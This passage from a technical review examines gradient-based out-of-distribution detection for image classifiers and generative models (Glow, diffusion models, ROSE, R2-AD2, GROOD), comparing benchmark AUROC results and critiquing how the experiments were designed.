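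Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use the gradient to edit the features instead of using its size as the anomaly score. They zero the 5% of features to which the predicted class score is most sensitive, then estimate the resulting energy score. They reason that a foreign image often gets its high score from a few features that happen to match a class, whereas a normal image's score draws on more features. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR95 from 26.55% for the unedited energy score to 7.91%. They did not compare their method with GradNorm.

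Backpropagation may be unnecessary even here. If only a linear layer follows the features, the gradient of a class score with respect to them is that class's row of the weight matrix, the same for every image assigned to the class. The gradient in Boundary-Probe is then one row minus the average of four others. A detector could compute this directly from the stored weights, so the backward pass would add information only if there were non-linear steps between the features and the class scores.

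## Gradient norms in generative image models

A generative model that assigns a density to every image provides an anomaly score, surprisal, without a backward pass. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this score can fail completely. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that turns an image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, which lets researchers calculate the image's exact density, or likelihood. They usually report surprisal for images in bits per dimension, the total number of bits divided by the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. The house numbers therefore scored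 as less anomalous on average, even though Glow was trained on CIFAR-10.

The same result occurred with a variational autoencoder, with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with a Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows did not prevent it. In the reverse pairing, a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images the higher surprisal, as expected.

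Part of the explanation is that SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less. Suppose a model is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 in each dimension, fitted to normal data, and foreign data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. The average of $z^2/2$ is 0.5 for the normal data and 0.125 for the foreign data, so the foreign data are less surprising by 0.375 natural-log units, or 0.54 bits, per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar formula for a simplified Glow, which predicts that SVHN will have the higher likelihood whatever the weights are, though the size of the gap depends on them. They also moved the pixel values of both datasets towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both. A constant image had a surprisal of only 0.59 bits per dimension.

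### The typicality test

As with the peak of a high-dimensional Gaussian, an image can have a very high density and still be unlike anything the model would generate. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* therefore tests whether an image's surprisal is close to the usual value. If $H$ is the average surprisal of the training images, the anomaly score is

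$$T(x) = \left|-\log p(x) - H\right| .$$

An image can now be anomalous because its probability is too low or too high. For a batch of images from one source, the test averages their surprisals before subtracting $H$. The threshold comes from many random batches of held-out normal images.

The test used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. With batches of two images, it flagged 42% of the SVHN batches and 1% of the CIFAR-10 batches. With batches of ten, it flagged every SVHN batch.

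The test fails when normal and foreign images have the same average surprisal. This happened with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where the CIFAR-10 images were on average even closer to $H$ than new faces were. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, a collection of letters. Even with 25 images per batch, the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches. Larger batches estimate the average surprisal more precisely, but this doesn't help when the two averages are equal.

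### Image encoding and the parameter gradient

Another weakness of likelihood is that it depends on how an image is encoded. The same colour can be described by its red, green and blue values (RGB) or by its hue, saturation and value (HSV). Converting between them loses no information, but it stretches some regions of colour space and compresses others. The likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume, so the conversion changes it.

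Suppose a model gives every brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 the same density, and a new encoding stores $t = x^2$ instead. The density of $t$ is $1/(2x)$, which is 5 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. The dark pixel now has nine times the density of the bright one, although the two had equal density in the old encoding.

In general, let $T$ be the conversion from encoding $x$ to encoding $t$, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The change-of-variables formula gives

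$$\log p_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The last term depends on the image and on the conversion, but it doesn't contain the weights. Its derivative with respect to them is therefore zero, and

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(t) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) .$$

Dauncey and colleagues present this proof as an argument for parameter gradients. They also calculated that converting the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images from RGB to HSV changed their surprisal by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. This range is wider than the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a conversion could change which images look anomalous. The typicality test has the same weakness, because recalculating $H$ removes only the part of the change that all images share.

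A change of variables can affect input gradients, because the change-of-variables term depends on the image and its derivative with respect to the image is generally not zero.

The result applies to one trained model whose density we express in two ways. A network trained on HSV images would learn different weights and could have quite different gradients. Invariance also doesn't make a score informative, since a score that gave every image the same value would be invariant too.

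### One normal distribution per layer

The simplest gradient score would be the length of the whole parameter gradient. Dauncey and colleagues found that its size differs between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers determine almost all of the total. Their method therefore treats each layer separately:

1. Calculate the log-likelihood of the image and run backpropagation once.
2. For each layer $j$, add up the squared derivatives to get $f_j = \|\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(x)\|^2$, and take the logarithm.
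3. Using normal images held out from training, find the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of $\log f_j$ for each layer.
4. Treat the layers as independent normal distributions and use the negative logarithm of their joint density as the anomaly score.

Apart from a constant that is the same for every image, the score is

$$A(x) = \sum_{j} \frac{\left(\log f_j(x)-\mu_j\right)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} .$$

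Suppose $\log f$ averages 2 in one layer and −14 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. An image with values of 3.5 and −12.5 is three standard deviations above the mean in each, so the two layers contribute equally. In the ordinary squared norm, the first would contribute about 33 and the second about 0.000004.

The formula squares the deviations, so an unusually small gradient counts as much as an unusually large one. This makes the score more like a typicality test on gradient sizes. It doesn't depend on unfamiliar images having larger gradients, although Dauncey and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that they should.

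The normal distributions have some theoretical support. Under ideal conditions, Rao's statistic for a layer follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each weight. The logarithm of such a variable is close to normal when the layer has many weights, and Dauncey and colleagues' histograms fit this well. The assumption that layers are independent is harder to defend, because the gradient sizes of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated. The sum therefore counts some evidence more than once. A covariance matrix for the 1,353 layers of their Glow model would have only about 1.8 million entries, so a detector could correct for this if it had enough non-anomalous images to estimate the matrix.

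### Approximating the Fisher information

Rao's statistic would require inverting the full Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. For a Glow with 44 million weights, the matrix would have about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ entries and take up about 7,700 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Dauncey and colleagues in effect replace each layer's part of the matrix with a single number times the identity matrix. This discards all correlations between weights, both within and between layers, and all differences in typical gradient size within a layer. To check the approximation, they estimated small blocks of the true matrix, covering up to 50 weights at a time. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. This is limited support for the approximation, because in a block of 50 weights, the sizes of the 49 other entries in each row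 would add up to nearly ten times the size of the diagonal entry.

Bergamin and colleagues keep one value for each weight, its mean squared derivative over the training data. This corrects for differences in scale within a layer but ignores correlations. They add the results over the whole network instead of scoring layers separately. They also add $10^{-8}$ to each weight's value to avoid dividing by almost zero, and Dauncey and colleagues point out that this could erase the contribution of layers with very small gradients.

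The most detailed approximation is in ROSE, a detector from Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*. They start by asking how much the best weights would improve on the current ones if the new image joined the training set. To second order, the answer is proportional to Rao's statistic. ROSE then exploits the error-times-input form of a layer's gradient. If $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ the backpropagated error, the layer's Fisher matrix is approximately

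$$F \approx \mathbb{E}[hh^{T}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{T}] ,$$

where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block would have about 69 billion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 524,000 between them. ROSE uses them to find the main directions in which the gradient varies, and then measures the variance along each direction. It retains much of the correlation within a layer and drops the correlation between layers.

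ROSE also combines the layers differently, by standardising each layer's statistic and taking the largest, so only unusually large gradients can raise the score. Suppose, for example, that a network has 1,353 independent layers whose standardised values follow a standard normal distribution for normal images. The sum of their squares averages 1,353, with a standard deviation of about 52. An anomaly that reaches 10 in a single layer raises the sum by only about 100, or two standard deviations, but it far exceeds the usual maximum of a little over 3. A shift of 0.5 in every layer raises the sum by more than six standard deviations but the maximum by only 0.5.

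All three groups tested a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one image at a time:

| Method | What it keeps of the Fisher matrix | How it combines layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergamin and colleagues | One value per weight | One sum over all weights | 0.766, 0.794 (two models) |
| Dauncey and colleagues | One value per layer | Sum of squared deviations | 0.875 |
| Choi and colleagues | Approximate correlations within layers | Largest layer | 0.940 |

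Each group trained its own networks, so the differences in their results may not come from the Fisher approximations. Dauncey and colleagues used a cruder approximation than Bergamin and colleagues but got better results, which suggests that keeping the layers separate matters at least as much as the accuracy of the approximation.

### A finer approximation that did worse

Bergamin and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they computed several scores on the same five models: two versions of PixelCNN++, two of Glow and one hierarchical variational autoencoder. The models differed somewhat between the two datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for single images.

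| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.152 | 0.100 |
| Typicality | 0.651 | 0.778 |
| Gradient norm | 0.871 | 0.809 |
| Rao's statistic, one value per weight | 0.913 | 0.728 |
| Typicality and Rao's statistic combined | 0.915 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient norm beat the approximate Rao's statistic on all five models, even though the statistic is meant to correct the norm's scale. Bergamin and colleagues suggest that ignoring correlations does more harm in the larger networks needed for natural images. But the norm failed badly in the reverse test, where the model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Dauncey and colleagues' layer-wise score reached 0.966 on that pairing with Glow, so gradient sizes can be enough to detect anomalies even where a single norm fails.

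The combined score uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1925. It converts each test result into a p-value, the share of normal images with a result at least as extreme, and adds the logarithms:

$$X^2 = -2\left(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2\right) .$$

If the two tests are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for normal images. Two p-values of 0.05 give an $X^2$ of about 12, or a combined p-value of about 0.017. Combining the tests makes sense because typicality and Rao's statistic fail in different situations. It also gives the user a principled way to limit false alarms, although this worked well only for the Fashion-MNIST models.

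With PixelCNN++ and Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, none of these scores exceeded an AUROC of 0.59 in detecting the near anomalies of CIFAR-100. The gradient scores do well mainly when the two datasets look very different.

The surprisal figures also call for caution in interpreting the rest of the table, because a very low score can still reflect good separation. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.100 into 0.900, which is better than any gradient score in that column. The forward pass therefore separates these two datasets very well, but as with reconstruction error on cars, a user would need known anomalies to discover which end of the ranking is normal. The reversal would also be wrong for a model trained on SVHN.

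Comparing an image's surprisal with the size of its compressed file is a way to make anomalies score higher than normal images, and it takes little computation. Simple images tend to have high likelihoods and also compress well, so the compressed size indicates how much of the likelihood is due to simplicity. Choi and colleagues tested this score, called input complexity, against ROSE on a mixture of foreign datasets. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, both had an AUROC of 0.932 when input complexity used the PNG format. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, ROSE did better overall (0.885 against 0.811) but much worse on MNIST digits (0.562 against 0.922).

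ROSE had a clearer advantage on variational autoencoders. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it scored 0.918 on the mixture, compared with 0.826 for input complexity. Input complexity scored 0.172 on random noise, which compresses badly, while ROSE detected it perfectly. ROSE also matched likelihood regret, which scored 0.913 by refitting the autoencoder's encoder to each new image and measuring the improvement in likelihood. ROSE uses one gradient instead of refitting, and it processed about 110 images per second, compared with about 2.5 for likelihood regret.

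Even ROSE responds strongly to simple image properties. Its AUROC on CelebA faces rose from 0.778 at normal brightness to 0.954 when Choi and colleagues reduced the brightness to a fifth of normal, and to 0.976 when they raised it to 1.8 times normal. On LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, ROSE's AUROC was 0.526, close to chance.

### Single images and batches of five

Dauncey and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with the typicality test. They trained a Glow model on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four, for 20 pairings. The datasets were SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels). The table shows selected AUROCs for single images and for batches of five.

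| Trained on → tested on | Typicality, 1 image | Layer gradients, 1 image | Typicality, 5 images | Layer gradients, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
| GTSRB → SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.612 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet32 → SVHN | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
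| ImageNet32 → CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.851 |
| ImageNet32 → CIFAR-10 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.671 |
| Average of all 20 pairings | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.969 |

For single images, the gradient score did better on 17 of the 20 pairings. It solved the problem with CelebA that the typicality test had failed to solve, and its largest gains were on models trained on traffic signs. It did much worse when the normal data were diverse. With the Glow model trained on ImageNet32, celebrity faces usually scored as more normal than new ImageNet32 images.

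The two-sided score may explain this. If the gradients of ImageNet32's own images vary widely in size, many will be far from the average. Faces resemble one another, so their gradient sizes could all fall near the middle of that range. SVHN causes the same problem for likelihood, but with pixel values instead of gradient sizes.

Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector should reject every dataset in these tests. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 both contain photographs of animals and vehicles, with no clear difference in content. This is a fair defence of the result of 0.438 for this pair, but it is less convincing for datasets of close-up faces.

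At least one of the high scores also warrants caution, because it seems to depend on how the layers are combined. With the Glow model trained on ImageNet32 and tested on traffic signs, the layer-wise score reached 0.997, but it fell to 0.448 when Dauncey and colleagues combined the same layers with Fisher's method instead of a joint density. The two methods usually gave similar results.

Batches help the gradient score because the method adds the five gradients before measuring the size of the sum. As in the earlier example with pairs of Gaussian samples, this reinforces any component that the foreign images' gradients share. If that component makes up a fifth of each gradient's squared length and the rest is unrelated, the squared length of the sum is $25 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.8 = 9$ times that of a single gradient, compared with 5 times for normal images whose gradients share nothing.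 The typicality test gains less because averaging surprisals cannot separate two groups with the same average. With five images, the gradient score for faces under the ImageNet32 model rose from 0.300 to 0.851, while the typicality score rose only from 0.286 to 0.429.

This helps only if the images arrive in groups from a single source, such as one faulty camera. A single anomaly among four normal images would contribute much less to the sum.

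### Partly trained models

The usual argument for gradient scores assumes a well-trained model whose loss is nearly flat for normal data. Dauncey and colleagues seemed to confirm that this assumption matters when they tested a variational autoencoder that produced poor images. Its gradient score averaged only 0.542 for single images, and they concluded that detection depends mainly on how well the model captures its training data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score reached 0.590, whereas ROSE had scored 0.907 on the same pairing with a different variational autoencoder. ROSE's better result could come from its model or from its more detailed Fisher approximation.

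In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) applied the layer-wise score to Glow at several points during 250 epochs (passes through the training data). With SVHN as the normal data, the average AUROC for single images was 0.975 after 10 epochs and 0.923 after 250. The model's generated images kept improving while its anomaly detection got worse. They suggest that the score relies on textures, colours and other simple features, which the model learns early.

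More training helped in other cases. With ImageNet32 as the normal data, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.895 after 40 epochs to 0.999 at the end of training. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC against ImageNet32 rose from 0.589 after 100 epochs to 0.700 at the end, but the 100-epoch model did better on the other three foreign datasets.

The comparison also favours partial training. For each normal dataset and batch size, Montazeran and Köthe compare the final model with a different early epoch, apparently chosen for its results. A user without known anomalies couldn't choose an epoch this way. Montazeran and Köthe also fitted the Gaussian distributions to the same test split that supplied the normal images for evaluation, though this probably matters less, because they estimated only a mean and a standard deviation for each layer. The experiments support the weaker claim that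 a detector may not need a fully trained model, but they give no rule for when to stop training.

Some of their results are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. For a fully trained Glow with ImageNet32 as the normal data, they report an AUROC of 0.9998 against CelebA and 0.9996 against CIFAR-10. Dauncey and colleagues obtained 0.300 and 0.438 with the same kind of model and almost the same score. Near-perfect separation of ImageNet32 from CIFAR-10 is surprising because the two datasets have such similar contents. The score may have detected a difference in how the images had been reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, though neither paper confirms this or rules it out. Dauncey and colleagues note that even the resizing method can change such results considerably.

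### Diffusion models

Diffusion models do not provide an exact likelihood. The model used by Dauncey and colleagues removes noise in 1,000 steps, so calculating even a lower bound and its gradient took about a minute per image. They instead used only the loss for the last step, which removes the final trace of noise. This loss is the squared difference between the noise they added and the noise the network predicted. Like the likelihood, it often ranks foreign images as more probable than normal ones.

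Layer gradients brought little overall improvement over typicality for the diffusion model. For single images, their AUROC averaged 0.726 over the 20 dataset pairings, compared with 0.704 for typicality, and each method did better on ten pairings. Gradients did better on all four other datasets when the model was trained on CelebA. But when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.901 with typicality to 0.557 with gradients. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the method had less information to use, because the diffusion model has 276 layers and their Glow model has 1,353.

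Random noise may be part of the problem, because the gradient depends on the noise added to the image and the method normally uses a single draw. In a separate test with batches of five images, using five draws raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.846 to 0.987. Some pairings got worse, including SVHN against GTSRB, which fell from 0.972 to 0.822. The average over all pairings rose only from 0.879 to 0.899, and Dauncey and colleagues concluded that extra draws bring little or no gain. But that average hides large changes in both directions, and the single-image failure may be due as much to the noisy loss as to the gradients.

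On average, the gradient score worked best with the least noise. But for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, increasing the noise from step 1 to step 64 raised the AUROC for batches of five from 0.846 to 0.935.

Jaziri and colleagues use this variation in DISC, a detector that records several measures of image similarity at many stages of the denoising process. DISC does not use parameter gradients. They designed it to identify the type of anomaly, because many detectors that separate normal images from foreign ones give overlapping scores to different kinds of foreign images. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any single-number score has exactly the same distribution on some foreign distributions as on the normal data.

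This applies to both a gradient norm and the sum over layers. The layer-wise method computes 276 numbers for each image and adds them up, so two images can have the same total but differ in which layers are unusual. A detector could keep the numbers separate and compare their pattern with patterns from known kinds of images. That would reduce the blind spots but not remove them, because very different images can still share all 276 values.

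## Comparing a new gradient with reference gradients

A detector that keeps the gradient's parts separate, instead of combining them into one norm, has to learn which combinations are normal. It can train a second classifier on gradients from normal and anomalous inputs, or store normal gradients and measure how far a new one lies from them. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) trains a second classifier on gradients from ordinary image classifiers. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to more kinds of anomaly.

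### Confounding labels and layer profiles

Lee and AlRegib needed a loss that doesn't depend on the correct label. They use a single artificial target, the confounding label, which marks either no class or at least two classes as correct. Their standard choice marks every class as correct and is the same for all images. They could also have computed one gradient for every possible class, but the amount of computation would grow with the number of classes.

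The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If $f_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, the loss and the backpropagated error for the all-classes label are

$$L = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log\sigma(f_c), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = \frac{\sigma(f_c)-1}{C} .$$

Fitting this label means raising every class score at once. In ordinary training, raising all the scores by the same amount never lowers the loss, because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

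Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients because of the feature-extraction hypothesis, which Igoe and colleagues later questioned. In their example, a classifier of dogs and horses has to fit the label "car". For a familiar photograph, it only needs to connect existing features to the new label.

The backpropagated error at the output does not have to follow this pattern. Suppose a ten-class network scores a familiar image 9 for one class and −1 for the others, and scores an unfamiliar image 0 for every class. Before the division by ten, the error has length 2.19 for the familiar image and 1.58 for the unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar image still produces larger gradients, the difference must come from the activations and weights earlier in the network.

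The detector records the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights or biases in the network. This gives a profile

$$v(x) = \left(\|\nabla_{\theta_1}L\|^2,\; \|\nabla_{\theta_2}L\|^2,\; \dots\right) ,$$

which a small network with two fully connected layers classifies as normal or anomalous. Because this network learns from examples of both kinds, it works whether anomalies have larger or smaller gradients.

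Lee and colleagues use the word "purview" for the extra capacity a trained network would need to represent inputs unlike its training data. In their example, a classifier trained on MNIST digits had much larger gradients for house numbers and photographs than for new digits, although the losses and activation sizes of the two groups overlapped. The gap in gradient size was smaller for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and smaller still for one trained on ImageNet. They attribute this to richer features, but their ImageNet classifier was only 32% accurate, so its gap may be smaller because it learned its task less well.

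The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet classifier. The Mahalanobis version combines distances from several layers and shifts the image slightly along its input gradient.

| Normal images | Foreign images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis | Gradient profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, resized | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.969 |
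| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, fixed | 0.896 | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.858 |

In every row, the small network had trained on other images from the same foreign collection. Lee and AlRegib used 40% of the images for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing, while Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the images each time. Even when the small network had trained on labelled CIFAR-100 images, the gradient profile detected such images less well than the highest class probability, which requires no anomalies for training. The gap was wider on a DenseNet, where the gradient profile scored 0.821 and the highest class probability 0.879. Layer-wise gradient sizes seem to leave out much of what distinguishes near anomalies.

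### Corrupted and adversarial images

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the profile could separate clean images from damaged versions of them. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The detector was at least 98% accurate, and more accurate than Mahalanobis distance, for every kind and level.

Results on the traffic signs of CURE-TSR varied more. At the mildest level, accuracy was 94% for rain but about 50%, no better than guessing, for noise and for a dirty lens. This makes the CIFAR-10-C results look suspiciously good. There, the detector recognised the mildest brightness change with 98.5% accuracy, even though clean photographs differ greatly in brightness. It may have learned traces of how the corrupted files were produced, which the experiments don't rule out.

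The adversarial tests are more informative because some used attacks that the detector was not trained on. The next table gives AUROCs for attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. FGSM changes an image in one step along the input gradient, and BIM and PGD take several smaller steps. C&W searches for a small change that causes a wrong answer, AutoAttack combines several attacks, and the "semantic" attack turns the image into a colour negative.

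| Attack tested | Profile, trained on the same attack | Profile, trained on BIM | Mahalanobis, tuned on BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.610 |
| C&W | 0.971 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| AutoAttack | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.857 |
| Semantic | 0.902 | 0.605 | 0.706 |

A detector trained only on BIM lost little accuracy on other attacks that add small, calculated changes to an image. The result for PGD is unsurprising because PGD is closely related to BIM, but C&W and AutoAttack are harder tests. The detector did only slightly better than chance on colour negatives, which are a different kind of anomaly. The attacks were designed to fool only the image classifier, so the table doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to evade it.

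Some of this success may be possible without gradients. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.051 on AutoAttack because the classifier was more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.949, and a detector trained on labelled attacks could learn to do this from the classifier's output alone.

The choice of label made little difference for most foreign images. When Lee and colleagues replaced the confounding label with the predicted class, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.998 on SVHN and from 0.969 to 0.951 on resized ImageNet images. It fell more on some attacks, such as BIM, where it dropped from 0.962 to 0.888. The target mattered much more for GradNorm, which can't learn from examples whether a large gradient is normal.

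### The effect of known anomalies

Huang and colleagues objected that training on the foreign datasets can overfit the detector to the test and gives it information a user wouldn't have, so they retrained Lee and AlRegib's detector on ImageNet gradients, with uniform random noise in place of the foreign images. The retrained detector averaged an FPR95 of 70.15% and an AUROC of 0.783, while GradNorm averaged 54.70% and 0.863 without using any example anomalies.

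The noise-trained detector still beat GradNorm on close-ups of textures, with an FPR95 of 43.39% against 61.42%, perhaps because textures are the foreign images most like noise. The drop from AUROCs near 1 in the original tests to 0.783 doesn't measure the benefit of training on known anomalies, because ImageNet is also a harder test. Huang and colleagues give no ImageNet result for the detector trained on real foreign images.

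Researchers also use anomalies to tune the settings of Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, so the original comparison wasn't equally unfair to every method. A more useful control for judging gradients would be the same small network trained on each layer's activation sizes, with the same anomalies. Lee and colleagues plot the activation sizes but don't report such a detector, so we can't tell from their results how much the gradients contributed and how much the labelled examples did.

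### R2-AD2 and gradients from several stages of training

R2-AD2, the detector that Schulze and colleagues compared with GradCon, keeps every derivative instead of reducing each layer to a length. It trains an autoencoder on normal data and saves copies after 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Each copy computes the reconstruction loss and its gradient for a new input, which gives a sequence of three gradients:

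$$g(x) = \left(\nabla L_{10}(x),\; \nabla L_{15}(x),\; \nabla L_{20}(x)\right) .$$

A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, turns this into a score between 0 and 1. A normalisation layer first rescales the gradients, because they can become very small late in training.

The recurrent network trains on normal inputs, known anomalies and random noise, with the noise labelled as anomalous. Its normal inputs come from a quarter of the normal training data that the autoencoder does not train on. Otherwise the recurrent network would learn from the gradients of examples the autoencoder had already fitted, and new normal inputs might look anomalous.

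The main experiments used 100 known anomalies, but ten were enough for R2-AD2 to beat a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error on average. When one in ten of the supposedly normal training examples was an unlabelled anomaly, R2-AD2's average performance fell by 6%, compared with 13% for reconstruction error.

Known anomalies are less useful if future ones differ. Schulze and colleagues tested this on seven datasets by leaving some types of anomaly out of training. R2-AD2's AUROC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.83 for DevNet, which used the same labelled anomalies, and 0.80 for reconstruction error. On DarkNet, R2-AD2 trained on traffic from the anonymity network Tor and was tested on both Tor and VPN traffic. It scored 0.86, against 0.62 for DevNet and 0.54 for reconstruction error. But reconstruction error did better than R2-AD2 on CoverType, a forestry dataset (0.76 against 0.64), and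 on KDD, a test of intrusion detection (0.95 against 0.87). Schulze and colleagues suspect that the semi-supervised detectors overfitted to the known anomalies on KDD.

Comparing R2-AD2 with an older detector, A³, comes close to the control missing from the work on confounding labels. Like R2-AD2, A³ trains a second network on normal inputs, known anomalies and noise, but it uses the autoencoder's activations instead of gradients and needs no backward pass. With 100 known anomalies of the types used in the test, A³ averaged 0.86 over the ten datasets and R2-AD2 averaged 0.93. A³ was slightly better on both image datasets, with 0.98 against 0.97 on MNIST and 0.95 against 0.92 on Fashion-MNIST.

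However, A³ uses only one autoencoder. When Schulze and colleagues limited R2-AD2 to one training stage, its average fell by 6%, to about 0.87, almost the same as A³'s. Most of the advantage over activations therefore seems to come from using several stages of training. The one-stage version also replaced the recurrent layers with ordinary ones, so this evidence is imperfect. A version of A³ that used activations from three stages would better test whether the gradients matter.

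### GROOD and the artificial anomaly prototype

ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, avoid labelled anomalies by inventing a reference point for them. They start with a trained classifier and average the features of the training images in each class $c$ to get a class prototype $p_c$. They then add an artificial anomaly prototype $q$ and treat it as one more class. If $h$ is the feature vector of a new image, the probability assigned to the anomaly prototype is

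$$\pi(h) = \frac{e^{-\|h-q\|}}{e^{-\|h-q\|}+\sum_{c} e^{-\|h-p_c\|}} .$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to some normal class. Only one distance depends on $q$, so the derivative is the same whichever normal class is chosen:

$$\nabla_q L = \pi(h)\,\frac{h-q}{\|h-q\|} .$$

This gradient has length $\pi(h)$ and points from the anomaly prototype to the image's features. Moving $q$ against the gradient would take it away from those features, which would make the image look more normal.

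The gradient is taken with respect to $q$, an artificial point that is not part of the network or the image, so it is neither a parameter gradient nor an input gradient. The formula gives this gradient without backpropagation. GROOD computes the gradient for every training image in advance and uses the distance from a new image's gradient to the nearest stored one as the anomaly score.

If a normal image's features lie 2 units from its class prototype, 10 from the anomaly prototype, and much further from every other prototype, its gradient has length 0.0003. A foreign image whose features lie 8 units from the nearest class prototype and 7 from the anomaly prototype has a gradient of length 0.73. If all the stored gradients are close to zero, the distance to the nearest one is also about 0.73, whatever the direction of the new gradient. Direction can affect this distance only if some normal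 images have gradients of noticeable length.

To place the anomaly prototype, GROOD averages a training image's early-layer features with the early-layer prototype of the image's second most likely class. It passes the mixture through the rest of the network and averages the results over many images. The resulting point represents images near the boundaries between classes.

The gradient is a function of the features and the stored prototypes, so it can't contain information that the features lack. The obvious comparison is therefore with the nearest-neighbour distance between features. The table gives AUROCs on near and far anomalies under the OpenOOD test procedure.

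| Normal data and classifier | Near: features | Near: GROOD | Far: features | Far: GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.802 | 0.789 | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 0.816 | 0.834 | 0.932 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 0.789 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.894 | 0.889 |

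GROOD did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, with its largest gains on ImageNet. On the ResNet-50, it had the highest score of any method tested for near anomalies, just ahead of NCI, a detector based on neural collapse, which scored 0.786. On far anomalies, GROOD scored lower than both NCI, at 0.955, and ASH, which prunes activations, at 0.951. On the near anomalies for CIFAR-100, it scored lower than using the highest class probability to detect anomalies, which reached 0.803.

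It also performed more consistently across architectures than some competitors. On the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, ASH scored between 0.446 and 0.532, and GradNorm was below chance in all four tests.

ElAraby and colleagues tested the parts of the method on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the anomaly prototype | 0.799 | 0.843 |
| Length of the gradient (L1 norm) | 0.894 | 0.924 |
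| Gradients with respect to the class prototypes | 0.899 | 0.927 |
| GROOD | 0.912 | 0.938 |

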